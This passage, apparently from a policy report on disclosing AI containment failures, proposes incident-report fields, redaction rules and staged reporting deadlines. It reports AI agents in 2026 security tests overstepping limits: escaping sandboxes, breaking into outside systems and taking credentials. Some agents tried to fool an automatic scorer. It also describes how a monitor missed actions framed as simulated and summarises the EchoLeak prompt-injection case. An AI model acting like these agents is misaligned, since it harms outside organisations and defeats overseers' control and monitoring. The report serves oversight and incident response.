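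AI misuse, by contrast, often exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which is useful in daily life and which nobody can patch. Detection software might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

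Shevlane and Dafoe also answer researchers who say that attackers could do the work anyway. A government might reproduce a model from scratch, but many other malicious actors couldn't, and a decision to publish has to take account of all of them. They also argue that researchers shouldn't excuse themselves because a rival will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

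That advice suits labs that publish new capabilities, but most of an incident report doesn't describe new capabilities. A lab can close an open internet connection in hours, more easily than most vendors can patch a product. Relatively few organisations test frontier models, so most of those that need to act are also easy to reach. Shevlane and Dafoe list both features, an available solution and an easy way to spread it, among the conditions that favour publication. In an appendix, they extend their framework to accidents by replacing the attacker with a careless user of the technology. Containment failures fit that version better, and a careless lab is less likely to cause an accident after reading about someone else's.

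Their argument is stronger for the parts of a report that describe the model, because a model's tendency to reason its way past a warning is more like people's trust in a familiar voice than like a flaw that a vendor can patch.

The contrast with software has also weakened since 2020. If an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit in half an hour, a vendor's fix no longer gives users the head start that Shevlane and Dafoe assumed. Their case for caution now applies to some software flaws too.

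### Transcripts and monitors

Reports about AI agents carry two risks that reports about ordinary software don't. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published transcript of an escape could become training data. A later model might then learn the escape technique, or learn that AIs break out of containment when a task seems impossible.

OpenAI's technical report offers indirect evidence that agents can carry such lessons forward. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were still open. However, that model had learned from its own attempts at tasks during training, which probably influenced it much more than one transcript among billions of pages would. The case therefore makes the risk plausible but does not show that a published transcript would have the same effect.

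One precaution is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else on the web. The publisher puts it in the transcript, and developers search their training data for it and remove any document containing it. If a model can complete the string after seeing the first few characters, the model has almost certainly trained on marked text.

Canary strings keep a transcript out of training data only if developers choose to filter for them. They also disappear when someone quotes, translates or summarises the transcript, so a developer who filters out the original may still train on articles about it. A model that can't complete the canary string may still have trained on the text, because models don't memorise all of their training data.

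A canary string also doesn't stop an agent from finding the transcript online during a task. OpenAI's agents searched the internet for the answers to their test, so a transcript containing a solution could help another agent cheat even if no model trained on it. A lab can cut the solution and the technical steps from the public version and give the full version to researchers under an agreement. Withholding the rest of the transcript would add little protection, since news coverage has already made the general behaviour widely known. Developers can also use transcripts to test their monitors or train models against the behaviour.

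A detailed description of a monitor could also help later models avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term transferability for the way knowledge about defence can become knowledge about attack. Grover's developers had also built a detector for its fake articles. When they used it to remove the articles it could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe took this as one reason not to make a detector freely available.

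Anthropic faced this choice in September, when it disclosed that one of its monitors caught far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could also read the model's reasoning. A later model trained on this disclosure might learn that a monitor is less likely to flag its actions if it describes everything as simulated. But any lab with a similar monitor can now hide the reasoning from it, or run it with and without the reasoning and compare the results. Anthropic was probably right to publish, because the weakness is likely to be common and a lab can fix it quickly.

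Some details could help attackers more than the field, such as the exact instructions a lab gives a monitor in current use or the score at which the monitor alerts staff. Other labs run different monitors and would learn little from these details, but a model under that monitor, or a person trying to misuse the model, could learn exactly how far the model can go without triggering an alert.

### Details from low to high risk

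The table ranks details from least to most useful to an attacker or a later model. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above, because nobody has measured how much AI incident reports help either of them.

| Detail | Possible gain for an attacker or later model | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, number of runs, model involved, whether its access has ended | Almost none | Leaving out dates that would identify a victim |
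| Missed alerts and internal decisions | A hint that staff respond slowly | A change in the lab's procedures |
| Type of boundary fault, such as an open connection | An idea of where to look | Checks by other labs and evaluators |
| Excerpts from the model's reasoning | Behaviour for a later model to imitate | Cutting technical steps; a canary string |
| Name of a flawed product | A reason to search that product for flaws | A fix from the vendor |
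| Full transcript | Methods, answers to tests, information about victims | Redaction, or access for selected researchers only |
| Settings of a monitor in current use | A way to avoid it | Replacing the monitor |
| Prompt that reliably triggers harmful behaviour | A ready means of misuse | Retraining, though only partly |
| Explanation of an unpatched flaw | Most of what a skilled attacker needs | Waiting until most users have installed a fix |
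| Working attack code, or valid passwords for an exposed system | Everything needed for an attack | Waiting until the targets are no longer exposed |

Details that reveal little separately can be dangerous together. A product's name, its version and the type of fault might be enough for someone with a capable model to find the flaw. A lab therefore has to consider what it, the vendor and the victim have already made public.

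## What should a report contain?

Most of what belongs in an incident report is of little use to attackers, so security is a weak reason to leave out detail. The organisations that published accounts in the summer of 2026 had no agreed list of what to include, so when a fact is missing, readers can't tell whether the author didn't know it, was protecting someone or found it embarrassing.

### Earlier proposals

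About a year before these incidents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a method for finding out why an agent failed. They divide the causes into three classes:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one task to the next, such as its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools).
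- Contextual factors are particular to the occasion, such as an ambiguous task, more access than the task needs, or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook information, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

"Cognitive" here refers only to flaws visible in the agent's output. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think like people.

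To identify the causes, investigators need activity logs that record all inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffolding. They also need documentation of the exact model version, its training and any recent changes, and details of each tool, including how the agent got access to it. If they want to rerun the incident, they also need settings such as the random seed and, in serious cases, access to the model itself.

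Ezell and colleagues apply the method to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the recipient doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two errors would need different fixes, but the public advisories don't contain enough information to tell which occurred. Investigators would need the logs and the model's reasoning.

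The method works well for the agent's part in a containment failure, but it leaves out some of the human part. Ezell and colleagues drew on an aviation scheme that also covers poor supervision and organisational practices, but their own three classes cover neither. When OpenAI's responders advised on 27 June that a suspicious run could continue, their mistake fell outside all three classes because it was not in the agent's design, its task or its handling of the task. The method also doesn't cover how the lab searched for other cases or when it told the victims.

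The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, has a broader form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a database of product recalls, and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date, the name of the system, the steps to reproduce the incident and the actions taken in response are optional.

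None of the 29 criteria specifically covers the intended boundary, the safeguards in force, the agent's instructions, missed alerts, the number of runs searched or the details withheld. This is partly deliberate, because the OECD wants anyone to be able to submit a report, and a member of the public wouldn't know most of these things. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may want more information from people with privileged access. The form is a reasonable way to count incidents across countries, but a lab could complete every mandatory field and still leave out most of what another lab would need.

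The OECD also distinguishes an incident, which leads to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly do so. Its online monitor uses AI to apply these labels to news stories. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, classifies the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as a hazard because "no realized harm or incident is described", although its own summary says that the agents hacked outside companies. Another, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), says that a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. The first entry's label fits the events less well than it fits the article the entry relied on, which was about future dangers, and the monitor can't correct for what news coverage leaves out.

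Other proposals deal more with the reporting system than with the contents of a report on an escaped agent. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out standard content for a mandatory regime, which they would combine with voluntary and citizen reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including who reports, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report. The final reports under the EU's Code of Practice are closer to such a report, but they go to a regulator, and the Code doesn't specifically require the prompt or the number of runs searched.

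### A standard with eleven fields

A report on a containment failure should describe the intended boundary and identify who set it and who last checked it. A job title or team is enough. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a barrier failed or was never there, or whether the lab or its contractor has to change. The accounts of Irregular's tests still don't make clear which company was supposed to close the connection.

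The report should next list the models, their versions and the safeguards in force, because these determine how relevant the incident is to products people use. The lab should also say which missing safeguards would have helped. Anthropic tested this and found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, while the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. The report should also state how much reasoning the agent was allowed, because OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the improvised message board.

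Labs should publish the agents' instructions in full, since a paraphrase can leave out the line that matters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, pointed out that AISI had published its exact prompt, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. This let readers debate whether the agents had broken the rules. From the prompt, Schneier concluded that they seemed to have found loopholes instead. One of his readers picked out a line that began "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted AISI's admission that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Schneier's conclusion goes a little far, because GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.

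A lab that reports telling a model to stay in scope should say when it did so, because the timing of an instruction matters as well as its wording. When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

The timeline should include missed alerts and decisions to continue, with dates, because other labs can learn more from those than from a list of the agent's exploits. The list of key events at the end of OpenAI's technical report goes back to 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the package service, and includes the responders opening an incident on 5 July and stopping the runs on 19 July. But it omits the sighting by staff in May, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, and the restart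 of testing on 7 July. All three are in the body of the report, but someone who read only the list would see the responders' successes and miss their mistakes.

For each affected party, a report should state what the agent took or changed, when and how the lab told them, and whether the lab has yet to reach them. It can do this without naming them. In July, Anthropic disclosed that it was still trying to reach one of three organisations, which is useful to know because that organisation might not yet have changed its passwords.

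The lab should say how many runs it searched and how. Otherwise, a low incident count may only mean that the lab didn't look very hard.

A report should separate what the agent did from what it supposedly believed. Logs can usually establish the actions, but beliefs and motives are interpretations, as Anthropic's withdrawn explanation showed. OpenAI's report says that its agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood found instead that the agents could already produce an answer to any task before they attacked Hugging Face, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both explanations fit the same actions, but they suggest different fixes, because hiding the answers wouldn't stop agents that wanted to fool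 the scorer.

A report that claims to know what a model believed should also explain the method behind that claim. Anthropic numbered the excerpts from its models' reasoning by the action that followed, so readers could see what the model did next. It also found that answers depended on how researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning and 27% when researchers described the question as a private note.

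A report should explain the causes of the failure in the lab's infrastructure, training and organisation. A lab that explains only the infrastructure implies that a better firewall would solve the whole problem. OpenAI explained the training well, disclosing that one of the runs behind its research prototype had increasingly rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. It disclosed much less about the organisation. It didn't explain why the responders thought on 27 June that the run could safely continue, and wrote that it was still reviewing its processes separately.

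A lab should date every fix and state whether it is finished or planned. OpenAI described some tools that it "is developing" under headings that read "Changes made". Where possible, a lab should also report a test of the fix. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The simulation may not predict behaviour on real systems, but the figures give readers more to judge than a promise to improve training.

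The last two fields cover what the lab doesn't know and what it has withheld, with a reason for each omission. These should be separate so that it is clear what needs more investigation and which decisions to withhold need review. Statements such as "we found no evidence" belong among the unknowns unless the lab says where it looked.

### Why the denominator matters

In July, Anthropic found unauthorised access to real systems in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. Dividing one rate by the other would suggest that AISI's agents were about 1,900 times as likely to misbehave as those in Anthropic's runs.

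Anthropic's and AISI's figures are not comparable because they come from different searches and settings. Anthropic's total covered many evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI's covered a single evaluation on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately left open throughout. AISI also counted a wider range of behaviour, including attempts to deceive people, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins.

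Such a rate can mean little, as Anthropic's own figures show. In August the company found a seventh run with a break-in, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 even though the number of known break-ins had risen.

A more useful denominator is the number of runs in which the same failure could have happened. For Anthropic's July incidents, that would be the number of runs of the three affected exercises in which the connection was open. Anthropic's July account doesn't include that number. If there were 60 such runs, the failure rate was one in ten, which is close to AISI's figure, but if there were 6,000, it was one in a thousand. Labs should break this number down by model and exercise, as AISI partly did, because an average can hide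 the fact that one model causes most of the failures.

The number of runs searched is a useful measure of effort only if the search can recognise an incident. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known. The wider search found all four, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16 (0.5⁴). Anthropic also already knew about these four when it ran the wider search. A lab could better estimate its search's detection rate by hiding altered copies of known incidents among its transcripts and reporting the share found.

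OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed "millions of model rollouts" (individual runs) but didn't give an exact number. Its report also doesn't include the number of agents that took the ExploitGym test. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, but OpenAI's report doesn't give the total needed to turn that count into a rate.

### How the 2026 reports compare

The table scores three organisations' reports as full, part or none on each field. The OpenAI column covers its technical report of 26 August, the Anthropic column its July account and September assessment, and the AISI column its summary of 4 August and the prompt it published.

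| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary and who set it | Part: describes the network, but not who was responsible for it | Part: open by mistake; unclear who should have checked | Full: internet access allowed on purpose, with the reason |
| Models and safeguards | Full | Full | Full |
| Instructions | None | Part: paraphrase, then one transcript | Full: exact prompt |
| Timeline | Full, but the closing list omits key decisions | Part: dates of the review, but only months for the intrusions | Full: first and last days, alert and shutdown |
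| Affected parties | Part: one company unnamed; few dates except for Hugging Face | Full: unnamed, but all notified by September | Part: GitHub named; no dates |
| Runs searched and method | Part: "millions", no exact count | Full | Full |
| Actions apart from beliefs | Part: motives mixed into the account | Full in September, not in July | Full |
| Causes | Part: little on the organisation | Part: little on the organisation | Full for the causes it controlled |
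| Fixes with dates | Part: containment dated, later work mostly not | Part: few exact dates | Part: containment dated, later work not |
| What is unknown | Part | Full: limits given for each method | Full |
| What was withheld and why | None | Part: explains missing transcripts, but left out a deleted user account in July | None |

AISI gets full marks on eight fields, Anthropic on five and OpenAI on two. These scores measure how much each organisation disclosed, not how safe it is. AISI had an easier job because its incident lasted only a few days and it had no product to protect. OpenAI had to reconstruct months of activity across many tests, and its timeline is the most detailed of the three.

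The clearest omission is OpenAI's prompt. Forlini reported that ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a company can use unchanged or adapt. OpenAI didn't respond when Fortune asked about the prompt. It could have said in one sentence that it used a template unchanged, if it did, and any changes it made might help explain why the agents behaved as they did. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not consider the prompt an important security measure. That would be a poor reason to omit it, because Anthropic thought a prompt that clearly defined the scope would probably have kept its own models off the internet.

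Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat conference. Hugging Face had published specific lines of code in its own account. Omitting the code is easy to defend, since it is the part most likely to help an attacker and a description is enough for most readers. It is harder to defend leaving out messages that OpenAI had already made public, since this protected very little. The report does quote one short request for a file, from 12 May, but its example of how agents shared answers is made up, so readers can't check it.

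All three organisations did badly at explaining what they had withheld. OpenAI called one affected company "Organization 1" without saying why, although it may well have had a good reason. Anthropic did better by explaining that it had withheld transcripts to protect the victims. But readers of its July account would not have known that the description of the damage was incomplete.

### The public version and the confidential annex

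The public version should include all eleven fields, some in shortened form. It can give the boundary, the models and safeguards, the timeline, search, causes, fixes and unknowns in full, unless an entry would expose an unpatched flaw. The full entries for the other fields may need to go in a confidential annex for regulators or outside investigators.

Ezell and colleagues make a similar division. They would put redacted logs, the exact model version and basic information about tools in the report, and have the developer keep complete logs and internal documentation for investigators who ask. For a containment failure, the annex should hold:

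- complete transcripts, including the technical steps
- the identities of affected parties who don't want publicity
- details of flaws that others still have to fix
- the settings of monitors in current use
- any part of the prompt that contains test answers or reliably triggers harmful behaviour
- the contract terms or internal messages that show who was responsible for the boundary

The items on that list that could help an attacker are those near the bottom of the previous section's risk table. But the main objection to publishing the contract terms is commercial, so the public version should describe what they required, even if the wording stays in the annex.

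A lab could easily use an annex to hide embarrassing facts, so the public version should list every item in the annex, with the reason for withholding it and a date or event that will end the secrecy. An entry such as "Explanation of a flaw, until the vendor releases a fix" would be enough. Someone outside the lab should also check whether the reasons are valid. In one precedent, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, including the redactions in the public version.

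Confidential access also has limits. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what they receive, and that the public gains little if the findings stay private. They suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular summaries of trends. Trend summaries would be less useful for containment failures than for common incidents, because there are only a few labs and a few cases, and most of the useful information is in the details of each case.

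Labs also have to keep the records until investigators need them. Ezell and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its policies. Those periods applied to customers, not internal tests, but Anthropic didn't find its January intrusion until August, and the evidence would have been gone under a 30-day limit. Labs should keep the complete logs of high-risk tests for at least a year, even if nobody has reported a problem.

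### The risk of boilerplate

A fixed form can encourage people to write as little as it allows. A lab could enter "misconfiguration" as the cause, "all affected parties notified" under notification and "enhanced monitoring" as the fix, and readers would learn little. Lawyers would probably reuse wording that had caused no trouble before. A form can also lead people to put unusual events in the wrong category, as the OECD monitor did when it classified several break-ins as a hazard.

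These drawbacks are real, but reports written without a form also fall back on stock phrases. OpenAI promises "broader, more consistent visibility" and "higher-fidelity signals" in its plan of action, which followed no template. Stock phrases are easiest to write where nobody has asked for a specific fact. The form should therefore ask questions that are hard to answer vaguely, such as when someone first saw the behaviour, how many runs had an open connection, or what job title the person who approved continuing held. The OECD form relies heavily on lists of options, which make reports easy to count but give an engineer little information.

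A form also makes omissions visible. The missing prompt was easy to overlook in OpenAI's 37-page narrative, and a reporter had to point it out. Everyone, including the people at OpenAI who approved the report, would have noticed an empty box labelled "instructions given to the agent". Labs should be allowed to write "unknown", "withheld" or "not applicable" if they give a reason, because they will guess if the form requires an answer.

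The form should come with a free-form narrative, since no list can anticipate every kind of failure. AISI's most unusual finding was that agents in separate runs had found and reused one another's accounts. None of the eleven fields covers that directly, and a lab that only filled in boxes might have left it out.

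## When should each audience be told?

Some of the eleven fields take weeks to fill in. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first statement, and Anthropic took 41 days to replace its explanation of its models' behaviour. A company whose passwords were stolen can't wait that long, and it can change them without knowing why the agent took them. A single deadline would either delay the warning to victims too long or leave too little time for the analysis.

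### What each audience can do with a warning

A lab should tell affected parties within a day of identifying them, because a stolen credential works until its owner replaces it. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations the following Monday. The weekend's delay may have made little difference, since the intrusions went back as far as April, but a lab can't count on that, because OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face worker to control of several clusters.

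On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials in its own agents' files before it had established that those agents were behind the breach. It was right not to wait. The victim needs to know which accounts the agent used, when, from what addresses, and whom to call. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to settle who decides on such notifications "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for them.

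A vendor needs the details of a flaw as soon as the lab's staff can describe it, because it can't start on a fix without them. The lab should also say that an agent has already exploited the flaw, which gives the vendor a reason to fix it before others. The lab may need to send more than one message. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw on 6 July, and two days later its agents got out through a different flaw in the same product.

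Several incomplete reports are much more useful to a regulator than one. By the end of July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all knew that their models had got onto the internet during Irregular's tests. An authority that had heard from all four within 72 hours would have known the extent of the problem by early August, while the public didn't learn of Google's incidents until September. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis will produce "premature and unreliable reports". The Forum is a non-profit supported by six large AI developers, which would have to meet any such deadlines. Its warning is still a fair objection to requiring an explanation of causes within days, but a much weaker objection to requesting the date, the model involved and whether the activity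 has stopped.

Other labs should be told within about three days because they are running similar tests. They need to know what kind of boundary failed, what the agents did afterwards and what to look for in their own logs.

Most of the public can't do much in the first few days, so a first account within a week is soon enough if the victims already know. Anthropic and AISI both managed this, so a week is also realistic. Readers can wait longer for a full account, which has to explain causes.

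### The event that starts the clock

A 72-hour deadline could expire months earlier or later depending on when the clock starts. The main options are to start it at the event itself, the first alert, a reasonable suspicion of a containment failure, or confirmation of one.

The disclosure deadline can't be counted from the event, even though that would be fairest to victims, because a lab could miss it before knowing that anything had happened. Anthropic's January intrusion, for example, came to light in August. The incident report should still give the time between the event and its detection, because it shows how well the lab's monitoring worked.

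Starting the reporting deadline at confirmation rewards slow investigation. Suppose two labs have the same incident and must report within three days of confirming it. One assigns ten people, confirms the incident on day 2 and reports by day 5. The other assigns one engineer, confirms it on day 30 and reports by day 33. Both comply, but the second lab can report four weeks later because it assigned fewer people. A lab can also delay its deadline by requiring more proof before it treats an incident as confirmed.

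Starting at the first alert has the opposite fault. Cybersecurity tests consist of attacks, so the logs look suspicious even when nothing is wrong. Irregular writes that existing monitors flag most of the legitimate offensive actions that models take, and that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Take a million runs at exactly that rate, and a monitor that catches 95% of real incidents and wrongly flags only 1% of the other runs:

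*Real incidents flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95*

*False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999*

Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine, so a regulator that received all 10,000 would probably miss the 95 genuine ones. The error rates are invented, and Irregular's description suggests that 1% is optimistic.

Reasonable suspicion is the best starting event, and New York's law already uses a version of it. For a containment failure, it should mean that staff know facts that would lead a competent investigator to think an agent had probably crossed its boundary. OpenAI reached that point by 27 June, because its responders knew that agents were using the package service to get into the rest of the network. The decision to let the run continue was a judgement about severity. The sighting in late May might qualify too, though OpenAI has published little about what the staff involved knew.

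A lab could still avoid forming a suspicion by not examining alerts. To prevent this, an alert serious enough to page someone should start the clock after 24 hours unless staff have shown it to be false. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts also puts the burden on staff to show an alert is false. The clock should also start when the responders know, even if their managers don't. Otherwise, a warning that gets stuck inside the company, as OpenAI's did, would extend the deadline.

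### Grounds for delay

Doubts about accuracy justify withholding causes, motives and totals until the full report, but they justify withholding the whole incident only for the few days a lab needs to establish that the agent was its own. A short wait would not have fixed Anthropic's July account, because the missed intrusion came to light only in August and the new explanation in September. If Anthropic had held everything back until then, other labs would have gone about six more weeks without its warning.

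An unpatched flaw justifies withholding the method for two to four weeks, and the product's name for less time, but it doesn't justify keeping the incident itself secret. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July while the vendor was still working on patches.

Police may want an incident kept quiet so that a suspect doesn't flee or destroy evidence. That concern is weaker when the attacker is a lab's own agent, because the lab can stop the agent and preserve its logs. Hugging Face had better grounds for keeping quiet, since it didn't know who had attacked it. It had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder, but it published on 16 July anyway. A police inquiry could justify withholding a whole incident from the public if, for example, a person had deliberately directed the agent. The lab should then have a written request from the authority, with an end date. US securities rules offer a model.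 They let the attorney general initially postpone a listed company's filing for up to 30 days if the disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Even then, the lab should warn the victims unless the authority specifically asks it not to.

Lawyers can reasonably ask for a few days to check a statement, and for longer to consider admissions of fault or the meaning of a contract. But their duties are more about preserving evidence than keeping quiet. As ComplexDiscovery explains, a company that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve its agents' logs, and American courts can impose penalties if it loses them through carelessness. A company can publish the date of an incident and still preserve the logs. OpenAI had outside lawyers throughout its investigation, with CrowdStrike assisting them, and OpenAI still published a first statement within two days of the alert. Legal advice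 can therefore justify withholding an admission until the full report, but not withholding the fact that an incident happened.

A product launch or a share sale doesn't justify delaying disclosure, because customers and investors are about to rely on the information. A lab that isn't ready to disclose an incident before a launch can postpone the launch. Forkast, a news site, reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 26 June and that it went on sale on 9 July. OpenAI's agents took over the package service on 26 June, and responders discovered this four days before the launch. No published evidence shows that the launch influenced how OpenAI handled the alerts. But GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and buyers could have used an early account of what agents were doing in OpenAI's tests.

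### Warnings between labs

A private warning can reach other labs before the public account is ready, and the large American developers already have a channel for one. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three categories it covers:

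- Vulnerabilities in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- Threats to the models, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to them.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive hacking and model autonomy.

Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as checking their own systems, improving evaluations and preparing for incidents.

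The agreement probably covers an agent that breaks out and attacks a company, since that involves both hacking and autonomy. It less clearly covers an open connection in a contractor's test environment, because the fault is in neither the model nor its safeguards. Irregular, AISI and Hugging Face were among the organisations with the most useful information in July, but they were outside the agreement because they are not Forum members. The Forum said in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

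There is no public evidence that members used the channel for the July incidents. The Forum's latest listed update on information sharing, a brief of 12 May, credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" but describes none. The labs' own accounts mention other routes, namely OpenAI's public statement and private warnings from Irregular and AISI. Meta also heard from Irregular, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Model’s Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches*. The channel is confidential, so members may have used it without saying so. But if Anthropic had received a useful warning through it in early July, it would probably have started searching before 23 July.

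Competition law may make members cautious, because rivals that exchange information about products or release plans can look as if they are coordinating to limit competition. The Forum says it designed its system to comply with antitrust law, but its director told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) that companies need guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share, and on when information they give the government might become public.

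The legal risk seems manageable for a short warning about a containment failure. A warning such as "Agents reached the internet through our package service, so check yours" includes nothing about prices, customers or launch dates. The risk would be greater if the labs then agreed to all stop testing or delay their models. Each lab should make those decisions separately unless a government clearly permits them to act together.

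The Forum also argues that sharing information shouldn't trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because members would then share less. This is sensible for odd behaviour and most near misses, but it would be a mistake for a break-in, because a lab could tell its competitors and no one else.

The case for private warnings is strongest when several labs share a contractor. Irregular, one such contractor, says it usually completes an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours and runs at least thousands of simulations for each. If a lab waits three days to tell the contractor about an open connection, another lab's entire evaluation could run with the same connection open. The contractor is also the only party that knows all its customers. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which is respectable given that nobody had agreed on a procedure. It has since called for clearer ways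 to share information, with rules for handling transcripts set in advance.

Labs' contracts could require a contractor that learns of a containment failure to suspend the affected test and warn every customer that uses it within 24 hours, even if a confidentiality clause would otherwise prevent the warning. The customers could also agree on a date for a joint public statement. In July and August they published separately, and reporters had to work out how the cases were connected. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* wrongly reported that every incident revealed so far had involved Irregular's environment, when the Hugging Face breach had not.

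### A staged schedule

The schedule below is a synthesis of the evidence, and no regulator or lab has adopted it. The intervals are judgements, based partly on what labs managed in 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to affected parties | 24 hours after the lab identifies them | Accounts, times, what the agent took, a contact |
| Report to the vendor | 24 hours after staff can describe the flaw | The flaw, and that an agent has exploited it |
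| Notice to the regulator | 72 hours after reasonable suspicion | Dates, model, whether the activity has stopped, what is unknown |
| Warning to other labs | 72 hours after reasonable suspicion; 24 hours if they share the contractor | Type of boundary, what to search for |
| First public notice | 7 days after the lab suspects that an agent affected an outside party or took control of an internal system | The main facts and the dates of earlier alerts, without an explanation of causes |
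| Dated updates | Every 14 days until the full report | New facts, or a statement that there are none |
| Full report | 45 days after the first public notice | All eleven fields |
| Public corrections | 2 days after the lab confirms an error, with no end date | Old wording, new wording, reason |

Labs would report minor near misses to the regulator and other labs but would not need to issue a public notice for each one. If a report turned out to be a false alarm, the lab could withdraw it without having frightened the public. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have met the 45-day deadline for a full report. A lab that hasn't finished its analysis by then should publish what it has and give a date for the rest.

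Corrections should appear next to the original claim. Dubach argues that changing an account is a failure only when the author does it silently, because a dated correction preserves a record of what an organisation knew at each stage. OpenAI's page of 21 July places later updates above the original text, so readers can still see what OpenAI first said. Anthropic added a dated note to its July account on 3 August to correct the name of an evaluation. A withdrawn explanation needs a note even more than a wrong name does, because people will continue to find and cite the original page.

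### Replaying the OpenAI case

The table applies the schedule to the July breach twice, first starting from the 27 June alert and then from the 19 July alert. In the June version, the time allowed for issuing a public notice starts on 5 July, when responders discovered that agents controlled the package service.

| Step | What OpenAI did | Starting on 27 June | Starting on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
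| Notice to a regulator | Not publicly known | By 30 June | By 22 July |
| Warning to other labs | 21 July, through its public statement | By 30 June | By 22 July |
| Warning to Hugging Face | 20 July | Possibly by early July | By 21 July |
| First public notice | 21 July | By 12 July | By 26 July |
| Full report | 26 August | By 26 August | By 9 September |

Counting the deadlines from 19 July would have changed very little. OpenAI warned Hugging Face and the public before the deadlines, and the breach had ended six days before the alert. The main difference is that the first public notice would have had to list the earlier alerts, which readers did not learn about until August.

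With a June start, OpenAI would have had to describe the agents' behaviour to outsiders by 30 June, while the run was still going, and the person who approved the notice would have had to explain why it was continuing. Preparing a notice might also have drawn the incident-response leaders' attention to the message board. They could then have stopped the run or refused to restart the tests on 7 July. All 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so after the restart, according to the dates in Greenblatt (2026).

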